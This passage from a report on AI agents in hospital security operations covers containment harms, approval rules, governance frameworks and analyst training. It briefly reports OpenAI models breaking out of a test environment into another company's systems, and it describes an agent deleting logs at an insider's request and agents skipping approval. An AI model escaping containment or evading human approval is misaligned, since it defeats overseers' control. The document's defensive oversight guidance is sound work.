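Containment usually restricts hospital staff as well as the attacker. If the SOC isolates the imaging archive, an emergency doctor can't compare a new brain scan with earlier ones. If it disables a doctor's account, the doctor loses access to patient records and perhaps the ability to prescribe. Break-glass access may not help, because in many systems it only expands what a clinician can open after logging in. Pumps on an isolated network may keep delivering drugs but stop receiving updated dose limits, and bedside monitors may stop sending alarms to the nurses' station. The SOC can often restore a connection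 in minutes, but this doesn't undo harm to a patient whose treatment was delayed.

The CrowdStrike outage shows how widely a defensive tool can disrupt hospitals without an attack. On 19 July 2024, the company released a faulty update to its security software that crashed Windows computers worldwide. Researchers later estimated in JAMA Network Open that the outage had interrupted digital services at at least 759 US hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. Of the 1,098 services with measurable disruption, they classed 239 as patient-facing, 169 as relevant to hospital operations and 58 as relevant to research. These figures count interrupted services and don't measure how many patients were harmed.

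Although no AI verdict caused that outage, an agent that isolates computers would probably do so through the same kind of software, which runs on most of a hospital's machines. One bad decision, repeated across the network, could take hundreds of them offline before anyone responded. A cap on how many machines the agent may isolate in an hour would limit the damage.

Delay gives an attacker time to reach more systems. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) matched a list of ransomware attacks on US hospitals with claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to estimate the effect on deaths. About 3 in 100 Medicare patients normally die during a hospital stay. Among those already in hospital when an attack began, the figure rose to about 4 in 100. They estimated that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The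 size of the effect is uncertain because the study is observational and covers fairly few attacks. The study also leaves out patients with other insurance.

In June 2024 criminals encrypted the systems of Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for hospitals in south-east London. NHS England counted more than 10,000 postponed outpatient appointments and about 1,700 postponed procedures at the two worst-affected hospital trusts. A year later one of them, King's College Hospital, confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its review found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

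The doctors at King's lacked a result because a laboratory's computers were unavailable. A hospital that disconnects its own laboratory system to contain an attack creates the same problem, although it can warn the wards first. The disconnection may also last only an hour or two, whereas the Synnovis disruption lasted months. None of this evidence measures the harm of isolating one server for two hours, so each hospital has to estimate it, preferably before an attack.

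### The Health Sector Coordinating Council's rules for agents

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), which is voluntary for US hospitals, requires AI agents to have explicit human approval before they take a "consequential" action. The Council's list of these actions covers changes to patient records and treatment plans, clinical orders, messages to patients, access to records outside the immediate clinical context, billing, and anything irreversible or hard to reverse.

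The list is mostly clinical and does not include isolating a server or disabling an account. Its final item could cover some containment actions, and an agent that cuts off a device network may affect patients as directly as one that changes a prescription. Applying the rules to security agents seems reasonable, but this is an inference, because the guide was written with other agents in mind.

How much human approval an agent needs depends on its risk tier. For a critical-risk agent, a person approves every consequential action. For a high-risk agent, people approve categories of consequential action and the system logs each one. A medium-risk agent may carry out routine actions that people have approved in advance, with periodic review.

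The Council ranks agents largely by how close they are to patients and patient data, which makes a security agent hard to rank. It does no clinical work, but the logs it reads may identify patients, and its containment actions can stop clinical work. A hospital could avoid this problem by assigning a tier to each permission instead of to the agent as a whole. Isolating an office laptop might then be rated as medium risk and isolating a device network as critical.

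The logs must show what the agent did, what data it used or changed, what triggered the action, and who authorised the agent to operate. They must also include its reasoning, as far as the system can expose it. The agent needs its own identity and must not work under a shared human account. Then, if a doctor suddenly can't log in, staff can find out whether a colleague, an intruder or the agent disabled the account.

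Hospitals must also be able to stop an agent partway through a sequence of actions, hold the remaining actions for a person to review, and preserve the agent's state for investigators. The Council calls this "containment", which here refers to the agent rather than an attack. It requires hospitals to test this ability at least once a year and wants them to make sure that stopping the agent does not harm patients.

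A separate rule on AI credentials requires more than one person to authorise high-impact uses of the control that pauses or disables an AI system. That makes sense for a tool that clinicians are relying on, but one analyst should be enough to pause a security agent, because doing so does not interrupt treatment.

Appendix D of the guide sets out five levels of autonomy. The examples in the last column are inferences about how those levels apply to a SOC.

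| Level | The Council's description | Possible SOC example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assisted intelligence | AI supports decisions and people keep full control | AI summarises an alert |
| 2. Augmented intelligence | AI does complex tasks and people approve its actions | AI investigates and proposes isolating a server, and an analyst decides |
| 3. Partial autonomy | AI carries out decisions within set limits while people supervise | AI isolates office laptops, and an analyst can reconnect them |
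| 4. Conditional or high autonomy | AI acts independently and refers only exceptional cases | AI dismisses alerts, and nobody reviews the routine dismissals |
| 5. Full autonomy | AI operates without human oversight, which the Council considers theoretical in clinical care | AI contains attacks anywhere in the hospital with nobody watching |

A SOC can operate at two levels at once, such as Level 2 for containment and Level 4 for dismissal, and the hospital's board should hear about both.

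The levels describe how much an AI decides alone, which the Council treats separately from what the AI can do. It warns that a Level 2 system with tools may be more dangerous than a Level 3 system without them. For example, an agent with permission to disconnect a pump could do so if its approval step fails, while an AI that ranks the alert queue unsupervised has no means of doing so. The Council also places agents that carry out clinical actions by themselves at Level 3 or above, even if a person reviews the actions later, because the agent has already acted by then.

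### Guidance from CISA and its partners

In May 2026, six agencies from five countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies included the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC). Their guidance applies to all sectors and is more cautious than the Council's guide. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, whereas the Council's guide has a tier for agents that directly affect patients.

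Taken strictly, the agencies' advice would rule out an agent that can isolate anything a ward depends on. But they also say that agents should not take high-impact actions without prior human approval, so they evidently expect some organisations to use agents that can take such actions. Their examples of actions that need approval are system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records, and isolating a server affects its users in much the same way as a reset.

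Both guides call for approval, logs and a way to interrupt the agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an agent could classify its own plan as low impact and skip approval.

They also recommend separating an agent that reads from one that acts. This suits a SOC well because an investigating agent reads logs that may contain text written by an attacker. That makes it the component an attacker can most easily manipulate, so it should not be able to disconnect anything.

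They are less convincing when they suggest that several agents could approve an action of moderate stakes, with a human added for high stakes. Agents that share an incomplete record can all approve the same mistake, as AIDA's agents did.

The agencies want organisations to prioritise reviewing cases where a person denied an agent's action. A SOC that logs the reason for each refusal can find out whether repeated refusals are due to the agent's mistakes or the approvers'. A person should approve any request to delete logs before the agent acts on it. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because it has the permissions.

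The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) restated much of this advice in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It added that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders. It advises organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and extend an agent's autonomy only as they gain confidence in it. For a hospital SOC, that could mean starting with office laptops and adding device networks last, if at all.

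Operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as a hospital's operating theatre ventilation and medical gas supply, has its own guidance. CISA's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published in December 2025, names risks including models that drift over time and AI that bypasses a safety process. Cyber Compliance Watch lists human oversight and the inclusion of AI in incident response plans among its recommendations.

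The advice on AI agents is mostly about software with too much access, while the advice on operational technology is also about keeping an essential physical service running. Both concerns apply to infusion pumps, so a hospital would do well to ask whether the agent has permission to isolate a pump and what the pump will do once it loses its network connection.

### Who should approve each action

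SOCs automated containment before they had AI agents. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* describes response platforms that can block addresses, isolate computers and revoke access with minimal human input. An approval rule should therefore apply to the action, whether an agent, an older automated playbook or an analyst proposes it. The approvers listed below are suggestions.

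| Action | How easily staff can reverse it | Possible effect on care | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address | In minutes, once somebody notices what has stopped working | Usually none, but it may cut off an outside laboratory or a radiologist working from home | Analyst on shift, or the department concerned if the address belongs to a clinical partner |
| Disable an account | In minutes | Little for office staff, but a doctor or nurse may lose access to records and prescribing | Analyst for office and supplier accounts, clinician in charge for clinical staff |
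| Isolate a laptop | In minutes if the security software still responds, longer if somebody has to visit | Little in an office, but a ward may be using the laptop to give out medicines | Analyst for office laptops, nurse or doctor in charge for ward laptops |
| Isolate a device network | Possibly hours, if staff have to check each device after reconnecting it | Loss of central alarms, test results or dose updates for many patients at once | Incident lead, clinical engineering and clinician in charge together |

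Isolating a device network needs three approvers because each knows something the others don't. The incident lead knows how far the attack has spread. Clinical engineering, the department that maintains medical devices, knows what a pump or monitor does without a network. The clinician in charge knows which patients depend on those devices at the time and whether there are enough nurses to monitor those patients manually.

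The Council requires clinical representatives with real authority, "not merely advisory input", in AI governance decisions that affect care. The same should apply to containment, so the clinician must be able to refuse it. If the three can't agree, the hospital needs a named executive who can decide quickly.

A hospital's network layout determines how narrowly the SOC can isolate devices. In Help Net Security, Preuveneers recommends placing devices in their own network zones and allowing only the connections they need. The SOC could then cut a zone off from the rest of the hospital while the pumps inside it still communicate with their own server.

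Approval takes time, so it is worth having only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Let q be the share of proposed actions that are wrong, C the harm that a wrong action does, h the harm per minute from a real attack while the action waits, and t the delay in minutes. If approvers always decide correctly, approval is worthwhile when

q × C > (1 − q) × h × t

Suppose one in five proposals is wrong, approval takes 20 minutes and a real attack does one unit of harm a minute. Waiting for approval then adds an expected 0.8 × 1 × 20 = 16 units of harm per proposal. If wrongly isolating an office laptop does 5 units of harm, approvers who catch every wrong proposal prevent an expected 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit, so the AI should act at once. If wrongly isolating a device network does 500 units, they prevent 100, so the AI should wait for approval. Approval would still be worthwhile if they caught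 only half of the wrong proposals.

The result depends heavily on q, which could be much higher than one in five. In the earlier example of a hospital where one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack, about 92% of AIDA's escalations would be false alarms. If an AI proposed isolation after every escalation, q would be 0.92. For an office laptop, the left-hand side would rise to 4.6 and the right-hand side would fall to 1.6, so even laptops would need approval. Automatic isolation makes sense only when the trigger is much stronger evidence of an attack than an ordinary escalation.

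### Actions authorised in advance for the night

At three in the morning the clinician in charge may be with a patient and the head of security asleep. A hospital can prepare by deciding during the day what the night analyst may do without asking. The Council's provision for routine actions that people have approved in advance is the closest support for this in its guide, although it concerns AI agents and does not mention nights. A rule for supplier accounts might read:

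> Between 20:00 and 07:00, the analyst on shift or the on-call responder may disable a supplier's account and end its open sessions if the calendar shows no job and the supplier's operator cannot confirm one. They must phone the duty manager within 15 minutes. Each person may disable up to five accounts a night under this rule. The security manager decides at 07:30 whether to restore the accounts.

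The conditions are facts that somebody can check, such as a calendar entry. A condition such as "if the attack seems serious" would let the analyst or the AI decide how far their own authority extends. The limit of five keeps a mistaken rule from locking out every supplier. The morning decision matters because an automatic expiry could restore an intruder's access when nobody was looking.

The hospital should agree the list with clinical engineering and the clinical departments, and write down the exceptions. For example, a supplier that supports the intensive care monitors at night may need a different rule. The document should also name the systems that nobody may isolate without a clinician's agreement, and give the phone numbers of the clinicians who can agree. A contractor that covers several hospitals will need a separate list for each.

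Giving an AI the same advance permission is riskier because the AI applies it without checking whether the circumstances are unusual. An attacker who learned the rule could also exploit it, for example by generating suspicious logins under many doctors' names so that the AI locks those doctors out. The AI should therefore not have advance permission to disable clinical accounts, even if a human analyst has some power to do so.

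### The imaging archive case concluded

At 03:04 the night analyst escalated the supplier's login as uncertain. The on-call responder takes over at 03:08 and sees in the archive's own session list that the supplier's session is still open. The supplier's engineer has not yet called back. The responder can wait, disable the supplier's account or isolate the archive.

These figures are invented. The responder puts the chance of an attack at 30%. If an intruder stayed connected until morning, the stolen records and damage to the archive would amount to 1,000 units of harm. Isolating the archive would prevent 95% of that harm. Disabling the account and ending its session would prevent only 80%, because the intruder might have another way in.

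Isolation would do 400 units of harm whether or not there is an attack, because the emergency department reads scans from the archive all night. Disabling the account would do 5 units of harm, mostly by delaying the engineer if they turned out to be genuine.

net benefit = probability of attack × harm of attack × share prevented − harm caused

| | Isolate the archive | Disable the supplier's account |
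|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | 0.30 × 1,000 × 0.95 = 285 | 0.30 × 1,000 × 0.80 = 240 |
| Harm caused | 400 | 5 |
| Net benefit | −115 | 235 |

Disabling the account is clearly the best choice, and would be worth doing even if the chance of an attack were only 1%. Isolation would do more harm than waiting, and would become the better of those two only if the chance of an attack passed about 42%. Even if an attack were certain, disabling the account would still be better than isolation, by 795 units to 550.

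The ranking is less certain if the attack could be much worse. If the intruder might encrypt systems across the hospital, causing 10,000 units of harm, isolation would be only slightly ahead at a 30% chance of attack, by 2,450 to 2,395. Measuring stolen records and delayed scans in the same units is also a value judgement. Clinicians and managers should make that judgement in advance, because a responder working alone at night can't make it fairly.

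At 03:10 the responder disables the account under the night rule and phones the duty manager. They also end the session separately, because disabling an account does not always disconnect someone already logged in. Preuveneers recommends giving suppliers remote access only when they need it, for a limited time and with every session recorded. Under that arrangement, the account would not have worked at 02:40 unless the supplier had a job to do, and a recording of any session would show what the person did.

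The supplier's engineer calls at 03:22 to say that nobody at the company had connected. The responder raises the estimated chance of an attack to 95% and searches the archive for other changes. At 03:31 the responder finds an administrator account created at 02:52 from the supplier's session. The responder disables that account too, but an intruder who made one spare account may have made others. Disabling accounts now seems likely to prevent only 30% of the harm, compared with 95% for isolation.

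Isolation would therefore prevent another 650 units of harm if the attack is real, or about 618 after allowing for the 5% chance that it isn't. That exceeds the 400 units that isolation would cause, so the responder calls the incident lead, the imaging manager and the emergency doctor in charge. The imaging manager replaces clinical engineering here because the archive is a computer system that the imaging department runs.

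The doctor agrees but asks for ten minutes so that a radiologist can get to the scanner and read new images there, and staff can copy the earlier scans of two patients who may need surgery. These preparations would reduce the harm of isolation from 400 units to 250. If the attack causes damage evenly over the next four hours, waiting ten minutes adds about 26 units of harm from the attack but avoids 150 units from isolation. If encryption of the archive's files had already begun, most of the damage could have happened within those ten minutes, and the incident lead would have had good reason to refuse.

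The incident lead isolates the archive at 03:46. The record lists the AI's original verdict, the time and reason for each action, and the names of the three people who approved the isolation. It also includes a review time of 05:00, when they will decide whether doctors can use the archive again.

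## What security staff need to be taught

The imaging archive case depended mostly on ordinary security skills, such as checking whether a search that returned nothing had worked, and on knowing whom to call before isolating a system that doctors were using. A course on how language models work would have taught none of this. It makes more sense to base training on what each of the reviewers' tasks requires.

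### Seven skills and how to test them

The exercises and pass marks below are suggestions.

| Skill | Exercise | Test of competence |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate without AI | Work ten past alerts with the AI's output hidden | Justify a correct verdict on at least eight, and miss no attack on a system that patients depend on |
| Check evidence | Trace every claim in an AI report to a log record, when one claim is invented and one search ran on a disconnected log | Find both kinds of fault in a new report within 15 minutes |
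| Read scores and base rates | Work out how many of last month's escalations were probably real | Repeat the estimate for a different base rate and explain what it means for the next alert |
| Know the tool's typical failures | Sort 20 of the tool's past mistakes by cause | For five new alerts, name the evidence that the tool is most likely to miss |
| Know which systems patients depend on | Tour a ward and the imaging department with a clinical engineer | Given ten machine names, state what each does for patients and who can approve isolating it |
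| Override the AI | Reopen an alert, lower a verdict, refuse an action and stop one under way, all in a test copy of the tool | Do all four unaided, stop the action within 30 seconds and leave a record that a colleague can follow |
| Escalate to clinical staff | Phone a nurse or doctor who plays the clinician in charge | Explain the problem, the effect on patients, the options and the deadline in one minute |

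Security staff need to learn to investigate without AI first, because the other checks depend on it. Running a control search, for example, requires knowing how to write a SIEM search. In 12 of the 108 tickets that Banstola and colleagues examined in South Florida, the Companion's tools returned nothing and the analyst had to supply details about the device, user or traffic by hand.

Trainees usually find base rates easier to understand as counts than as a formula. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 alerts a month, five of them from attacks, and its AI escalates 90% of attack alerts and 2% of harmless ones. It will escalate four or five of the attack alerts and about 100 harmless ones, so roughly one escalation in 23 is real. A trainee who is asked how likely an escalation is to be real and answers "90%" has confused recall with precision. The trainer can then double the attacks to ten and ask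 again, and the answer becomes about one in 12.

The trainer should base the list of typical failures on the hospital's own tool, and the best source is the SOC's records of past overrides. Common causes include a search under the wrong machine name, a log that nobody collects, and background reading that the AI mistook for a finding. The trainer has to revise the list whenever the vendor changes the underlying model, because models differ widely in what they miss.

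Security staff need to practice overriding an AI agent, even though it looks simple. An analyst who has never stopped one may not know which button halts the action and which only closes the alert. They should learn the difference before an emergency, such as pumps going offline at three in the morning.

The phone call to a clinician is probably the least familiar task for security staff. "We have anomalous authentication from a third-party account on the archive server" gives a busy emergency doctor nothing to decide. A usable version would be:

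> Someone may have broken into the system that stores your scans. We want to disconnect it at quarter to four, for about an hour. You would not be able to open earlier scans. Can you agree to that, and is there anything you need first?

This call should be part of a larger exercise at least once a year. Health-ISAC, the health sector's body for sharing threat information, ran seven exercises in 2025. According to Health-ISAC, they repeatedly showed the need for a clear process for declaring an incident, containment fast enough to limit the effect on patients, and coordination between technical, operational and leadership teams. They also showed the value of being able to communicate outside the hospital's own network. If the hospital's phones run on that network, its exercise should include a stage when they stop working.

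### What training achieves

Awareness courses teach staff that AI can be wrong. Practice with feedback requires them to look for the AI's mistake, commit to an answer and find out whether they were right. A hospital may be tempted to offer only the awareness course because it is cheaper and attendance is easy to record.

The best evidence against stopping there comes from a trial reported by NEJM Clinician, in which flawed advice from ChatGPT lowered doctors' scores even though they had received 20 hours of AI training. The training did not make them safe from wrong advice, but untrained doctors might have done worse. The trial can't measure the training's effect because all the doctors had taken it.

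Experience in the job offers some protection against automation bias, but it comes late. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of moderately experienced readers from 81% to 25%, almost as large a fall as among inexperienced readers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents at two levels of training on written breast imaging cases. Residents at the higher level were much less prone to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), though the researchers want larger studies to confirm this.

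These readers differed in how much radiology they knew, and neither comparison tested a course about AI. A hospital should therefore be wary of spending most of its training hours on AI in general. Practice investigating alerts may protect analysts more, although none of these studies compared trained with untrained security analysts.

Training can also fail by making people too suspicious. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice (9.7% of all trials) but also 28% of the correct advice (20.8% of all trials). They were right about whether to accept the advice in about 64% of trials, and would have been right in 75% if they had accepted all of it.

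The researchers also gave some participants separate advice for each type of data, with explanations. These participants made the right choice in 66.9% of trials, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the overall advice. But they did better because they accepted the AI's advice more often, and they were no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

A test that counts only the wrong verdicts an analyst catches would give full marks to someone who rejects everything. A fairer measure is

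discrimination = share of wrong verdicts overridden − share of correct verdicts overridden

An analyst's score is the share of wrong verdicts they reject minus the share of correct verdicts they reject, so someone who accepts or rejects every verdict scores zero. Participants in the experiment scored about 11 percentage points. Training works if it raises this score. A lecture on the dangers of AI could easily raise both shares and leave the difference unchanged.

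### One practice session in detail

Medical educators have begun to combine teaching about AI with practice using it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then completed an exercise with an AI chatbot in a web application built for the purpose. A review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends that clinicians make their own assessment first, look deliberately for contradictions, and train on simulated cases in which the AI gives wrong advice. It also recommends a "time-out" when the AI's output conflicts with what clinicians see at the bedside.

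The session below applies these ideas to a SOC. It takes three hours, suits up to six analysts and uses 12 past alerts.

**Choosing the alerts.** The trainer needs alerts whose cause somebody confirmed, for example by contacting the engineer who had logged in. The label "closed as benign" records only what an earlier analyst decided, so it isn't reliable enough to grade trainees against. Few hospitals have many confirmed attacks. A contractor may be able to supply some from other clients with the names removed, or the hospital can record a simulated attack on a test network. The trainer should save each alert's logs before they expire.

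Five of the 12 alerts come from attacks. The AI wrongly labels three of these attacks benign and one harmless alert malicious. The tool's real mistakes are the best training material. If the trainer has to plant an error, they should take the justification from a similar alert where that justification was true, as in Bono's experiment, so that the report reads normally.

The first four verdicts are all correct. Dratsch and colleagues also made the first ten suggestions correct in the mammogram study, to establish the system's credibility. A deployed AI also earns trust by being right for weeks, and an obvious mistake at the start of a session would put everyone on guard. The analysts know that some verdicts are wrong but not how many.

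**Working the alerts.** Each alert takes ten minutes:

1. The analyst reads the original alert for one minute and writes down what evidence would settle it.
2. The analyst opens the AI's report and spends up to eight minutes checking it against the saved logs, the maintenance calendar and the staff rota. The trainer plays anyone the analyst wants to phone.
3. In the last minute, the analyst submits a verdict, an estimated chance of an attack, the record that best supports the verdict, and the next action. Nobody can change an answer after submitting it.

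If the evidence conflicts with the AI's verdict, the analyst takes a time-out and writes the conflict down in one sentence before deciding.

After every four alerts, the group stops for 15 minutes to compare their reasoning. The trainer reads out the records that people relied on, then reveals the cause of each alert. The written answers matter because people who have just heard the cause tend to remember having suspected it.

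Suppose that in the sixth alert, somebody who has stolen a nurse's password uses her account to open 300 patient records in 20 minutes, starting at 01:15. The AI classifies the activity as benign, attributing it to a clinical audit and noting that no large transfer left the hospital. It has not searched the rota, which shows that the nurse finished work at 20:00, or the remote-access log, which shows a login to her account at 01:09 from an address she had never used.

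Amir accepts the AI's verdict because audits do happen at night. Beth escalates because 300 records seems like a lot. Chloe escalates after checking the rota and then the remote-access log. Beth and Chloe both catch the attack, but only Chloe has evidence for it.

The eleventh alert looks almost the same. Another account opens 300 records in 20 minutes, and the AI again attributes this to an audit. This time the AI is right. The records department had booked the audit, and the staff member running it is on shift and answers the phone. Beth wrongly escalates again, while Chloe makes the same checks as before and dismisses the alert. Analysts who rely on general suspicion will get one of the two alerts wrong, so pairs like this help teach them which evidence separates an attack from ordinary work.

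Before moving on, every analyst who missed something runs the search that would have found it. Knowing where the remote-access log is and how to query it is more useful than hearing about it.

**Scoring.** An analyst who overrides three of the four wrong verdicts and one of the eight correct ones has a discrimination score of 75 − 12.5 = 62.5 points. One session can't establish competence, because someone with a 50% chance of spotting each wrong verdict would catch at least three of the four in 31% of sessions. Over three sessions with 12 wrong verdicts, the same person would catch at least nine only about 7% of the time. A SOC should therefore combine several sessions before it certifies anyone or takes anyone off the rota. It should also review each missed attack on a clinical system separately, because a good average can hide these misses.

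At the end of the training, the trainer has to tell the analysts that the mix of alerts was artificial. A third of the AI's verdicts were wrong and nearly half the alerts were attacks, but both would be rare on a real shift. Analysts who aren't told this may return to work expecting an attack in every second alert.

### Losing the ability to work without AI

Analysts can quickly come to depend on an AI. The South Florida analysts hardly used the Companion at first, but by the fifteenth week it was handling 65% of the SOC's tickets. When it was offline for maintenance, its three main users asked when it would be back, and one of them told Banstola and colleagues, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." All three had learned to work tickets by hand first, and the study did not measure whether they got worse at it.

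The Health Sector Coordinating Council calls skill loss "a particularly insidious form of AI dependency" because staff get worse at the manual fallback while they aren't using it. Its May 2026 guide requires a written fallback procedure for every AI system in a clinical or operationally critical workflow. It also requires hospitals to test the procedure at least once a year, in a discussion exercise or a live drill, and more often for high-risk systems. Staff who may have to carry out the procedure must be trained and demonstrate competence.

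AI triage is arguably operationally critical once a SOC relies on it to find attacks. But if a hospital cuts its internet connection to contain ransomware, analysts lose access to any AI that runs in an outside cloud, during what may be the largest incident they have handled.

The Council asks hospitals to estimate the effect of losing each AI system for one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and a week. For a SOC, the first problem is the number of alerts. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 alerts a day and has one analyst on each eight-hour shift. At ten minutes an alert, the three analysts can review 144 a day, leaving 856. After 72 hours, 2,568 alerts are unread. The fallback procedure therefore has to list which systems' alerts the analysts will review first and which they will leave unread, and someone senior should approve that list in advance.

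A live drill could run for one shift. The SOC hides the AI's output from the analysts, adds a few test alerts with known answers to the queue, and has the analysts follow the written procedure. A supervisor can still see the AI's output and step in if it flags something serious. The SOC then compares the analysts' accuracy and speed on the test alerts with the previous year's results. A discussion exercise also satisfies the Council's rule, but it can't show whether analysts still know how to write a search.

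One drill a year will probably not preserve analysts' skill at working alerts without the AI, although it may show that the skill is declining. Working five alerts a week with the AI's report hidden would take an analyst about 50 minutes. The analyst can then compare their findings with the report, which also checks the AI's work.

### How novices learn if AI takes the simple alerts

Tier-1 analysts have traditionally learned by working through simple alerts, which are also the easiest to give to an AI. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that if AI does all the ticket triage and log analysis, the industry will lose the work that trains its future experts. The people who remain could operate powerful agents but would not know the underlying systems well enough to step in when an agent fails. This is an argument rather than a measured result, but the mammogram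 study gives some reason to take it seriously.

The South Florida SOC employed mostly students, who stayed for one to two years and worked 10 to 20 hours a week. Banstola and colleagues offered the Companion only to analysts whom the managers considered experienced, so that errors in its drafts were less likely to be missed. All of them had worked there for at least six months, which at those hours is 260 to 520 hours, or roughly seven to 13 weeks of full-time work. They also received a briefing on what the Companion could do, which data it could reach and why they should treat its output as support for their own decision.

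That policy protects the SOC from a novice's mistakes, but it works only while novices still have alerts to learn on. Novices in South Florida had them because the Companion drafted reports only when an analyst asked. A hospital that lets an AI dismiss simple alerts by itself would have to set some aside for novices.

The hospital needn't set aside many alerts for this training. A novice learns very little from the five-hundredth successful mail login, and one of the Florida analysts valued the Companion because it took away "the boring procedural tasks" and left time to go deeper. A trainer could pick ten alerts a day, covering logins, data transfers, medical devices and email, and have the novice investigate them without AI. After enough of these, the novice could see the AI's report once they had submitted their own verdict. They would get ordinary access when they passed the tests in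 the table, however many months that took.

Novices also need to learn the SIEM's query language, even though AI now lets them avoid it. Ndichu and colleagues list a system called HuntGPT, which lets analysts question a detection tool in plain language and reportedly cut investigation time by 37% in a small evaluation. This makes it easier for beginners to start, but an analyst who has only ever asked questions in plain language can't tell whether the AI translated one into the wrong search.

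### What existing frameworks require

Most published guidance concerns awareness or the security of AI systems themselves. The education workstream in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025) promised definitions, videos and infographics, and a list of recommended courses. Its first product was a one-page glossary of ten terms. The glossary defines "hallucination" as false or misleading information from an AI. That definition is useful, but analysts also need to be able to spot an invented web address in a report. The glossary covers "bias" only in the sense of unfair results and omits automation bias.

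The Council's May 2026 guide goes further and assigns training by role. Clinicians learn what AI can and can't do and how to escalate a concern. IT and security teams learn AI architecture, defence against attacks on AI, and how to verify a model. Board members attend a yearly workshop. The topics for security teams would help them protect a diagnostic AI, but they don't cover the daily work of reviewing alert verdicts. The guide's policy template comes closer because it includes override procedures in IT staff training. The template schedules training when people join, every year, and whenever the hospital deploys or updates an AI system.

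The Council also wants staff to feel safe questioning AI outputs. Managers can easily undermine this, for example by complaining about a needless escalation. The Council's suggested metrics include the share of staff who complete training and the share who take the yearly refresher. Those figures measure attendance, so a hospital should also keep test results.

The NICE Framework, a US government catalogue of cybersecurity work, divides jobs into tasks and lists the knowledge and skills each task requires. It includes AI security as an area of competence. A hospital can use the same format to write its own tasks for alert reviewers, such as "determine whether a search returned nothing because there was no activity or because there were no logs". Tasks written this way are easy to turn into tests.

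Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act originally required organisations that develop or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Amendments relaxed this duty from 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the law no longer requires any specific outcome.

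*AI literacy*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the amended article. The duty covers people who use AI on the organisation's behalf, including contractors and service providers, so an EU hospital has to consider the analysts at its outsourced SOC. The measures must take account of people's existing knowledge and the setting in which they use the AI. The law doesn't require a certificate, a standard course or an AI officer.

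The Bundesnetzagentur advises organisations to record what they taught, to whom and for how long, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if somebody comes to harm. It suggests starting with basic concepts, then covering the particular AI in use, and then training people for their roles. A hospital could comply with Article 4 and still have analysts who can't spot a wrong verdict, so it has to set a higher standard for alert reviewers than the law does.

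Hospitals may get more specific help from the Coalition for Health AI, which has set up a group of nearly 100 members to write cybersecurity playbooks for hospitals and health insurers. According to DHI's *CHAI launches work group to write healthcare cybersecurity playbooks for frontier AI* (2026), published on 8 September, the Coalition planned to release them by the end of the year. One playbook will cover how security chiefs can use AI tools in their work, and another will cover defensive strategy. The Coalition's chief executive, Brian Anderson, gave the example of an agent that responds to an intrusion within milliseconds. Nobody can approve an action that quickly, so staff who work with such an agent would need to learn how to set its limits in advance and how to reverse its actions.

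### A minimum programme for a small hospital

A hospital with 100 beds and an outside SOC can't run a training department and doesn't employ the people who review most of the AI's verdicts, but it can split the training with the SOC contractor. The contractor trains its analysts to investigate alerts and check the AI, and the hospital teaches them about its systems. The hospital's staff learn to question escalations and act on them. The Council's minimum controls for hospitals of this size include role-based training and an incident plan with a way to switch the AI off.

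The programme below assumes three on-call IT staff and eight duty managers and senior clinicians.

| Who | What they do | Time per person in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's analysts | Practise on alerts with some wrong AI verdicts, and take a recorded briefing on the hospital's critical systems, suppliers and phone numbers | Paid for through the contract |
| On-call IT staff | Complete one full practice session, then work four alerts together in each of the other three quarters | 6 hours |
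| On-call IT staff, with the contractor | Run a yearly drill without AI, from the first alert to a decision on containment | 2 hours |
| Duty managers and senior clinicians | Take a practice call asking them to approve isolating a system, then discuss it | 1 hour |

This takes 32 hours of the hospital's staff time, plus preparation. The hospital can avoid much of the preparation by asking the contractor for practice alerts or by sharing a set with neighbouring hospitals. If 32 hours is too much, the hospital should cut the drill and the practice calls last, because an on-call technician who can't reach the right doctor will lose more time than one who misreads a confidence score.

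The contract should require the contractor to report how its analysts score on wrong and correct verdicts, to join the yearly drill, and to keep inexperienced analysts from reviewing the hospital's alerts alone. The Council's minimum contract terms for small hospitals include notice of updates and the ability to defer or reverse important changes. The hospital also needs that notice for training, because a new model may make mistakes that nobody has practised finding. After each major update, the contractor could send five verdicts that the new version got wrong, and the on-call staff could use them in their next quarterly hour.

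## How to measure whether human review works

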